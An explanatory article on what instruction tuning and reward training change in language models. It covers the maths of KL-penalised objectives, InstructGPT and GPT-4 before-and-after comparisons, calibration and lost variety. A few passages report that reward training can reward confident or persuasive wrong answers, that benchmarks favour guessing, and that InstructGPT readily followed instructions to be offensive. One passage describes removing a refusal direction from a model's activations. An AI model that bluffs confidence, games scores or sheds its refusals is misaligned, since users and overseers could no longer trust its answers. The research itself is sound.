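# What instruction tuning and reward training change in a language model, and what pretraining has already settled

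## The training stages and how to compare a model before and after tuning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train the model on trillions of tokens of text to predict what comes next. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. They then train the base model on much less data to answer requests the way people want, which is called post-training. The main forms of post-training are instruction tuning, which uses example requests with good answers, and reward training, which scores answers the model has written. ChatGPT and its competitors are all post-trained. They seem to understand much more than their base models, and researchers disagree about how much of that understanding comes from post-training.

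Course slides from the University of Washington compare responses to a simple sum before and after post-training. Given the text "Q: What is 2+2? A:", a base model continued with "Four. But when you differentiate it, it becomes 0." It then produced a new question in Chinese, about how fast one would have to move to catch up with light, and began to answer it using special relativity. After post-training, the full reply to "What is 2+2?" was "2 + 2 equals 4."

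Both replies get the sum right. The base model's ramble is consistent with its own task, since one quiz question often follows another on a web page. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* has a similar example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model by Meta. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A grader who read only the first words would have passed both base models' replies, though a user in a chat window would probably have thought the models were broken. The two arithmetic prompts also differ, because the base model had a question-and-answer format to continue and the tuned model did not. Many before-and-after comparisons contain differences of this kind.

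### From pretraining to verifiable rewards

In pretraining, the text itself is the training signal. At each position in each document, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. RLHF Book puts the usual amount of training text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, picked from a pool ten to twenty times larger. The loss is computed the same way for a tutorial, a forum quarrel and a list of exam questions without answers, and it doesn't favour true sentences over common ones.

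Mid-training comes next and has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually smaller than the first and larger than the second. The training data keeps some general text and adds specialised material such as code, mathematics and, often, instruction-formatted data. The model still learns by predicting the next token.

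In Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public data and checkpoints, pretraining is far larger than the stages that follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training, followed by 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents that extend how much text the model can handle at once. Post-training is smaller again. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the open model SmolLM3 went through about 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion unique tokens during it, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1.

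Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model on the responses, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which re-ran the later stages on the one-billion-parameter model OLMo 2, computed this loss only on the assistant's tokens, so the model was not trained to predict the user's request. Instruction tuning teaches the model to imitate one good answer per request, but gives it no information about which of two passable answers is better.

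Comparisons carry exactly that information, and people often find them easier to give than model answers. In the usual recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, developers sample two answers to the same prompt from the instruction-tuned model and ask a person which is better. They then assume that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the two scores fix the odds of the choice. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

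P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, and no particular score means "correct". To build a reward model, developers copy the tuned model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and minimise −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. The people who supply the comparisons agree only moderately with each other. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two early projects.

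Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the average score were the only goal, the best possible model would put all its probability on the top-scoring response and never write anything else. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. The reward model is also accurate only on text of the kind it learned from. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

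objective = average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over responses that the trained model produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to all responses. The constant β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, works from the same comparisons and dispenses with both the reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues started from the best solution of the penalised objective. In that solution a response's reward equals β times the logarithm of how much the model has raised its probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituted into the Bradley-Terry formula, the prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss on pairs, with A the preferred answer, B the rejected one, π the model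 in training and π₀ the starting model:

−log σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

Each step pushes A up and B down, and the pairs that the current model ranks the wrong way round get the most weight.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with a program that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs tests on a piece of code. The reward is typically 1 or 0. The mathematics is otherwise the same as in RLHF, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the two as a single case that differs only in the source of the reward. The source matters in practice because a reward model can give a high score to a fluent wrong answer that a sound checker of final answers would reject.

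The OLMo 2 re-run went through mid-training, SFT, DPO and then two rounds of RLVR, with each stage starting from the final model of the previous one. One of the Olmo 3 versions that Ettinger and colleagues released instead goes straight from the base model to RLVR. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that some recent methods drop the drift penalty entirely.

### The best solution under a drift penalty

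The penalised objective has an exact optimum, and it bears directly on whether reward can put anything new into a model. For a given prompt,

new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(reward of y / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. "Base" here means the model at the start of reward training, which is usually an instruction-tuned model already. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward in the role of evidence. Two consequences are immediate. A response with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward, and two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had before.

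Suppose the starting model solves a mathematics problem 2% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.2. The factor is exp(5), about 148.4, for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones. This gives a weight of 0.02 × 148.4 = 2.97 for correct answers and 0.98 for wrong ones. The tuned model therefore succeeds 2.97/3.95, or 75%, of the time, though the starting model could already have produced every one of those correct answers.

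The model stops at 75% because the objective penalizes drift by subtracting 0.2 times the divergence from the reward. At 75%, the divergence is 2.39, so the objective is 0.75 − 0.2 × 2.39 = 0.27. A model that gave only correct answers would receive the full reward of 1, but its divergence would be 3.91, which would lower the objective to 0.22.

Now suppose that the correct answer starts at one in a billion. The same factor of 148 lifts it to about one in seven million, which no user will ever see. Much depends on β, though:

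| Correct before training | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| one in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| one in a billion | 0.000015% | 0.002% | 33% |

Dymetman derives the general success-rate formula for 0/1 rewards and warns that using the same β on different base models does not give them the same treatment. To reach 90% correct, a base model that starts at 10% needs a β of about 0.23, while one that starts at 50% needs about 0.45.

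Actual penalties can be far weaker than the one in the table, so its bottom row does not prove that reward cannot create an ability. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* used a coefficient of 0.01 in its RLVR rounds and also multiplied its rewards by ten. Even without that multiplication, a reward of 1 gives a factor of exp(100), about 10^43, which in theory makes the one-in-a-billion answer nearly certain. In practice, sampling holds rare answers back, because the optimiser can only reinforce an answer that the model has written. If the probability of a correct answer is 2%, a batch of 16 attempts contains at least one about 28% of the time. If it is one in a billion, even ten million attempts have a 99% chance of containing none, and when every attempt earns 0, the reward gives the optimiser no direction in which to move.

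The formula also describes only the end point of an optimisation and treats each prompt separately. Real training proceeds in small steps and samples from the changed model after each one, so an answer that was too unlikely to be sampled at the start may appear halfway through. All prompts also share one set of weights, so practice on problems that the model solves 2% of the time may change how it approaches a problem it has never solved, for instance by making it more likely to check its work. The formula doesn't account for this transfer. How far it goes is an empirical question, and much of the argument relies on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

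Real networks can also lose answers that the ideal solution would keep. Dymetman built a toy example with 27 possible strings of three tokens, nine of them valid because the first and last tokens match, and trained a model too simple to connect the first token with the third. At β = 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on three of the valid strings, whereas the starting model restricted to valid strings would have given the other six about 49%. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on a single string. Dymetman presents this as a tendency, not a theorem, but it matches reports of reward-trained models whose answers become more accurate and less varied. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the formula in the Bayesian reading does not explain why, in one set of RLHF runs, the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the divergence.

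### What it could mean for reward to "fix" understanding

Experiments in this area measure apparent understanding, which is whatever passes for understanding on tests and with human judges, regardless of what produces it. A model can score well because it has worked out the answer, because it has memorised it, or because its answer sounds like that of someone who has worked it out.

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker's knowledge of a language allows them to say, from performance, what they actually say on a given occasion. The base model that answered "four" and then went on to write about relativity had the competence to do the sum but performed poorly. Many things can spoil a performance, so a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks the competence.

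The other distinction is between capability, what a model can do under some feasible set-up, and disposition, what it tends to do by default. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should know that the misconception is common, but it should not assert it in half of its answers. Similarly, a coding assistant needs to recognise common programming mistakes in order to correct them, but its own code should resemble the rare good code in its training data. Training that achieves this changes the model's disposition and may leave its capability unchanged.

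The claim that reward "fixes" a model's understanding could mean that reward creates the ability, that it makes an existing ability visible, or that it changes only how the answers look.

The natural evidence that tuning creates abilities is a task on which the base model gets nowhere and the tuned model does well. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, followed the one-billion-parameter OLMo through its pretraining and found several such tasks, including summarising news articles and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Scores on these tasks stayed flat throughout pretraining, however many worked examples the prompt contained, and fine-tuning helped most on this kind of task. But the same experiments also gave evidence against creation. When Sun and Dredze fine-tuned the intermediate checkpoints, they found that more pretraining had improved the model in ways that showed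 only after tuning, so the model was gaining something during those flat stretches that tests of the base model did not pick up. Another argument for creation is that performance can keep improving with very large amounts of tuning data. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a newsletter essay that favours the view that tuning draws out existing abilities, mentions a mathematics dataset on which performance kept improving up to 14.3 million instructions, but responds that most of the gain came early in that range.

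The second reading, elicitation, has been the developers' own account since at least 2022, when OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which announced InstructGPT, suggested that tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but which were hard to reach through prompts. The reasoning was that tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so it could not have taught the model very much. Interconnects compares the base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car, which a team receives at the start of the year and then makes much faster through aerodynamics. It reports that better post-training raised one open model's average score from 35 to 48, with most of the pretraining untouched.

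The budget argument has weakened. Ettinger and colleagues report that post-training took about 9 of the 56 days they spent on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, though some of that time went on trying out settings. A small budget limits how much tuning can teach, but it does not show that tuning taught nothing. The Interconnects essay also counts mid-training, when developers add billions of tokens of worked mathematics, as part of post-training. Under the more usual definition, which excludes mid-training, some of what the essay calls elicitation would count as teaching.

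The third reading is that the tuned model merely looks better. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that pretraining supplies nearly all knowledge and ability and that tuning mostly selects a format. The third reading is weak as a general account, because some gains after tuning can't be explained by a more polite tone. Interconnects objects that base models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems begin to write long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests, including logic puzzles. The reading is far more plausible when people do the scoring. A reward model trained on human choices will reward whatever swayed the people choosing, which may well include confidence and tidy formatting.

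These readings lead to different expectations about the base model. If tuning created the ability, no feasible amount of prompting, worked examples or resampling should get the base model to show it. If tuning made an existing ability visible, some feasible amount of these methods should work. If tuning changed only the style of the answers, human approval should rise while the share of correct answers stays the same. Different readings could easily apply to different abilities in the same model.

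It can also be hard to say whether training created an ability or revealed it. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps, all of which must be right. If training raises the model's reliability from about 82% to 98.6% per step, the share of attempts that solve the problem rises from 2% to 75%, the same figures as in the worked example. One can say that training revealed a solution the model could already produce, or that it gave the model a reliability it did not have. Both descriptions fit, so the definition of creation has to mention effort. An ability counts as new if nobody could have drawn it from the model before training with any feasible amount of effort.

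### Traps in the comparison

Base and tuned models are often tested differently even when the test has the same name, which makes it harder to decide between the readings by comparing scores. One reason is the scoring method, as Lambert explains in the lectures that go with his textbook. For base models, the standard method is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, without generating text, because base models could not always answer in a clean format. For tuned models, the standard since about 2024 has been to let the model write an answer and have a program extract the result. The first method tests whether the model ranks the right option above the wrong ones, while the second tests whether it produces the right answer in a form the program can find. Published scores for a base model and its tuned version may therefore not measure the same thing. Using generated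 text for both makes tuning look more powerful than it is, because the base model loses marks for rambling. Using probabilities for both may miss a real improvement in the model's ability to produce answers.

Few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains some solved examples before the actual question, is the usual remedy. Sun and Dredze gave their models four examples each, since untuned models tend to do badly without any. That is fairer to the base model, but the examples also show it what the task is and what an answer looks like, which is part of what instruction tuning would have done. It is reasonable to compare a base model with examples to a tuned model without them, or to give both models examples, but the two comparisons can lead to different conclusions about what tuning added.

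The wording of the prompt also affects results. Sun and Dredze tested fine-tuned checkpoints with prompts in the format of the training data, with bare inputs and outputs, and with a readable instruction. Matching the training format made a great difference for checkpoints from early in pretraining, but later checkpoints did about as well with the readable instruction. The choice of test matters too, because tuning can improve some abilities and weaken others. The models they tuned on classification tasks scored 61% worse on average at text generation tasks, while tuning on text generation did not change classification scores.

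Olmo 3 gives an example of a formatting problem that could be mistaken for a lack of ability. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instruction data into small mid-training runs, with and without the special tokens that mark the turns of a chat. The model scored 49 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without the tokens and 0 with them. Chat formatting in ordinary text, without the special tokens, gave 46. The model could still do the arithmetic, but it had started to put the special tokens in its answers, and mainly for that reason the grading program could no longer find the results. If a base model had scored 0 and its tuned successor 49, instruction tuning or reward training would have seemed to create the ability. The same report cites work in which correcting the prompt template improved scores by more than the reinforcement learning did.

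The "before" model may already have been trained on instruction data. The developers of Olmo 3 added instructions and traces of step-by-step reasoning to mid-training to prepare the model for post-training. When they compared two mixtures of equal size, with and without this material, the base model trained with it did better on every group of tests, scoring 48.7 against 43.1 in mathematics. The developers of Qwen2, a Chinese model family, also put instruction data into pretraining and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the text. Even when developers don't add such material, web pages from after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 contain chatbot answers. If the base model has already learned from instruction data, a before-and-after comparison understates what those data contribute. An ability that "was already in the base model" may be there only because the developers trained the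 model on such data a few weeks earlier.

Some base models refuse harmful requests before any safety tuning, although many people assumed that models learn to refuse only at that stage. When researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, the models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. In Qwen and Gemma, the base and chat models seem to share the mechanism for refusing. The researchers found a direction in the chat model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. Adding this direction to the base model's activations produced more refusals, and removing it nearly eliminated them.

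Leaked chatbot text could explain that for Qwen and Gemma. It is a poor explanation for LLaMA 1, which still refused about half of the requests even though its training data predate ChatGPT. Its refusals also differed from theirs. They were short and blunt, often claims not to understand or not to know how, and removing the direction did not stop them. People declined requests in writing long before chatbots existed, and a base model can learn the pattern from that writing and repeat it when it continues a conversation. How often it refuses depends on the prompt. In one informal check, Pythia 12B, an older base model with a documented training set, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled a user and an assistant. It refused all of them when an opening line described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite.

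## InstructGPT and GPT-4: what human feedback changed and what it left alone

OpenAI published two early comparisons of a model before and after human feedback, and their results seem at first to conflict. In 2022, raters strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its base model, but in 2023 the tuned version of GPT-4 did no better than its base on exams. Both models are now several generations old, and researchers have since repeated parts of these comparisons on newer ones.

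### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3. The team started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. The team then tuned the models on these responses.

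In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which scored responses from models of all three sizes. In the third step, reinforcement learning, each model generated about 256,000 responses to 31,000 customer prompts. This step needed no new human labels.

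In the first step, the model was already getting worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen after one pass through the training demonstrations. The team still trained it for 16 passes, because people gave higher ratings to models that had trained for longer. So even before any reward was involved, better prediction of good answers did not always mean answers that people liked more.

### What the raters preferred

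Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

GPT-3 did better when its prompt began with a text meant to put it into an instruction-following mode. Two members of the team each spent an hour looking for such a text, and with the better of their finds, InstructGPT's share of preferences fell from 85% to 71%. In the Bradley-Terry model, its lead fell from 1.73 points to 0.90, so an hour of prompt writing closed about half of the gap. The other half may be something that prompts can't supply, or more time might have produced a better prompt.

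In one published example, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts in French, while InstructGPT wrote a story. When another prompt asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice options and picked none. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and they note that GPT-3 did answer the question about code roughly half the time. Tuning taught the model to treat the prompt as a request. It is unlikely to have taught the model French or programming, because about 96% of the tuning data was in English and very little of it concerned code.

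The kind of request also matters. About 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for classification or question answering, the tasks standard benchmarks mostly test. The team also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of benchmark tasks phrased as instructions. Raters scored the resulting models about as highly as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and they preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

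Human feedback made the model more responsive to instructions, good or bad, but barely changed the toxicity of its text when the instructions didn't mention it. With no special instruction, the largest GPT-3 and the largest InstructGPT produced text with almost the same average toxicity, 0.231 and 0.234 on an automatic scorer. An instruction to be respectful lowered InstructGPT's score to 0.196 and left GPT-3's at 0.233. An instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible raised InstructGPT's score to 0.400, but GPT-3's only to 0.285.

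### Truthfulness and invented facts

InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks such as summarization where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

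The detailed scores, which come from models trained to grade the answers, suggest that reward training caused most of this change. With six solved examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave a true and informative answer 25% of the time. The version tuned only on demonstrations did so 27% of the time, and the version with reward training did so 75% of the time. The demonstrations raised the share of true answers from 28% to 52%, but almost all of the increase came from answers that were true but uninformative.

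A model can therefore appear truthful by avoiding definite answers. When prompted to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the 6-billion-parameter reward-trained model gave true answers 93% of the time, but only 19% of its answers were both true and informative. Reward training also did not improve truthfulness at every size, since the smallest InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size.

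When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT said that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged like this partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

### The benchmark cost of tuning

Reward training made the model worse at several standard tests. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with solved examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a scene.

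| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". Some of the loss may come from how the model words its answers. The two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2, score the word overlap between the model's answer and a short reference answer. A correct ten-word answer that contains all three words of the reference gets only 0.46 out of 1. On DROP, the RLHF model lost 14 points without solved examples and only 7.5 with them, which fits this explanation. On SQuADv2, the examples helped much less. HellaSwag compares the probabilities of ready-made options, so wordy answers can't explain the loss there.

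The remedy was to keep pretraining during the reinforcement learning. The team added a third term to the objective:

average reward − β × drift from the tuned model + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

They set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight passages of pretraining text for every response the model wrote. The last column of the table shows the result, which they called InstructGPT. Most of the losses disappeared, and the raters' preferences hardly changed. Since the passages came from the data GPT-3 had already trained on, mixing them in probably restored old abilities and added few new ones.

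A stronger drift penalty did not have the same effect. In tests on the smallest model, the reading scores never fully recovered, even when the team raised β to 2, a hundred times the usual value, and the reward dropped considerably. The penalty measures drift only on responses to customers' prompts, which may be why it protects other tasks so poorly.

### GPT-4 on exams before and after tuning

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from law school admission to wine theory. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining.

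Individual scores moved much more than the averages. The tuned model scored higher on 13 exams and lower on 15. In AP Chemistry, an American school exam, the score rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and in AP Microeconomics it fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. The microeconomics exam has only 30 questions, so that fall amounts to four answers. If every question counts equally, the tuned model got about eight fewer right out of roughly 3,300, so there is no sign of an overall gain or loss.

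But tuning had very little to add on this test. OpenAI's prompt gave five problems from a similar exam, each followed by an explanation and the letter of the correct answer. The model then wrote an explanation for the next problem and chose a letter, and the program cut off anything after that. A base model only had to continue the document. It didn't have to recognise a request or stop on its own, which InstructGPT's raters had found GPT-3 failed to do. OpenAI did not compare the two versions on essays and other free responses, because its method there probably favoured a model that can follow instructions.

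Raters can see a large gain where exam scores show none because the raters judged whole answers to open requests, while the exams checked only a single answer letter at the end of a prepared prompt. Raters can also be persuaded by wrong answers, so their preference alone doesn't measure ability.

OpenAI's inference holds up in a narrower form, for multiple-choice questions. With five solved examples, which is a feasible amount of help, the base model matched the tuned one, so RLHF had not created the ability to answer such questions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) later looked inside models and found a consistent result, with facts stored in nearly the same places before and after tuning. The comparison can't show whether tuning improved the model's ability to plan an essay or carry out a long task. OpenAI had also mixed training problems from two mathematics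 benchmarks into the pretraining data, so "pretraining" here covers more than reading the web.

In the same report, tuning made a large difference on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test. The base GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the RLHF version was far better. The wrong options are popular misconceptions, so tuning may have made the model less likely to repeat them without changing what it knew. However, OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain could be memorisation.

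Tuning does improve newer models a little on multiple choice. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The tuned versions scored 3.7 points higher on average than the base versions, with gains from 0.7 points for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 7.5 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The prompts contained no solved examples, so part of the gain may come from tuned models needing less help with the format. Post-training has also grown since 2023 and now often includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so GPT-4's result is weak evidence of what today's tuning can do.

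### Calibration before and after tuning

Tuning did make GPT-4 less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% probability are right. OpenAI plotted confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal, where the two are equal, and the tuned model's were much further away.

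Expected calibration error puts a number on this. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a base model answers 100 questions. It is 60% confident in 50 of its answers and gets 31 of them right (62%). It is 90% confident in the other 50 and gets 44 right (88%). Its overall accuracy is 75%, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of answers, is 2 points. After tuning, the model is 70% confident in 20 answers and gets 12 right (60%), a gap of 10 points. It is 98% confident in the other 80 and gets 66 right (82.5%), a gap of 15.5 points. Accuracy has risen to 78%, but the calibration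 error has risen to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 15.5 = 14.4 points.

A model can be well calibrated without knowing the answers. For example, a model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help identify the correct option.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in current open models. They computed the error over all four options of each question and tested the tuned models with both the base model's plain prompt and the chat format users normally get. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and both accuracy columns use the plain prompt.

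| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned | Calibration error, tuned, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 68.8 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 78.6 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 69.8 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 57.0 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
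| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.4 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Tuning added 13.1 points of error on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. The format matters partly because the models' confidence in an answer was higher when it appeared in the assistant's turn, as their own, than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn. The average difference was between 16 and 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked.

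The training objectives explain much of the damage. If many questions look alike to a model, and option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%, the pretraining loss is lowest on average when the model gives A a probability of exactly 70%. A reward of 1 for each right answer favors A more strongly, because A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3. Under a drift penalty with β = 0.1, the best solution multiplies the odds of A by exp(4), or about 55. The model then gives A a probability of 99%, although A is still right 70% of the time.

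Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite evidence that the reward models in RLHF tend to favour confident answers, whether or not they are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores better on average if it guesses, so developers who optimise for such scores will get models that guess.

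Researchers disagree about which stage of tuning harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly and that RLHF afterwards made it no worse. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also found that instruction-tuned models were overconfident, whichever data their developers had used. But *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which followed one Mistral model through its stages, found that the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. It assessed the meaning of whole answers and not just the probabilities of single tokens, which may explain some of the disagreement. It seems likely that both stages can harm calibration and that the amount depends on the data.

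*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models were well calibrated when they answered at once, but underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. Its proposed explanation is that a model can be calibrated only about answers whose probabilities it can estimate before it starts writing. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat version's answers depended more on how the question was worded.

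The lost calibration is often recoverable, which suggests that tuned models keep much of the information about how likely their answers are to be right. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* reduced calibration error, with almost no loss of accuracy, by assigning a little of the target probability to tokens other than the correct one during instruction tuning. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), further fine-tuning undid much of the damage from preference training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues improved calibration by up to 26% without any training, by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it and asking how likely it was to be right.

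### Generalisation and lost variety

InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to the kind of prompts the model had trained on. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested models on other kinds. They compared instruction-tuned and RLHF versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on two tasks. For summarisation, they trained the models on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. For instruction following, the tests included requests with several steps that built on each other. GPT-4 judged the outputs.

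The RLHF models did better than the instruction-tuned ones on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and their advantage tended to grow as the inputs moved further from the training data. The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the RLHF models had first gone through instruction tuning and were then trained further using human comparisons, about 64,000 of them for summaries.

Later experiments on other tasks suggest that generalisation depends heavily on the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models failed on changed instructions largely because every training example had used the same prompt. With varied prompts and worked reasoning in the training data, they matched or beat models trained by reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) points out that reinforcement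 learning had trained on eight times as many responses as the supervised method in its original comparison. Once the amounts were equal, supervised training generalised about as well on reasoning problems. The best data mixture outperformed reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from the reinforcement-learning side, so reward had still helped to shape the examples. Neither study repeats Kirk and colleagues' experiment with human preferences, but together they make it doubtful that reward training inherently generalises better.

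Kirk and colleagues also found that RLHF substantially reduced the variety of responses to the same input. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 inputs and measured how much the responses differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted each other. On some measures, RLHF also made responses to different inputs more alike, which suggests that the model had settled into one style for all requests. Multiple-choice exams don't measure this loss of variety, because each question has one right answer, but someone who asks for ten story ideas will notice it.

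Reward training causes only part of the loss of variety in a model's output. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured, after each step of tuning, how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token and how much its finished responses differ. Instruction tuning and reward training affected these two kinds of variety differently, so a model can lose one kind at one stage and the other later.

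## Conversational implicature before and after instruction tuning

People often convey meanings they don't state, which linguists call implicatures. Suppose Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies "I have to work." Juan has declined, although his sentence doesn't mention the party. Esther can infer this because she assumes his reply is relevant to her question and knows he can't be at work and at a party at the same time. A model may have learned every fact that Esther uses and still fail to infer that Juan declined.

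### A yes-or-no test of indirect answers
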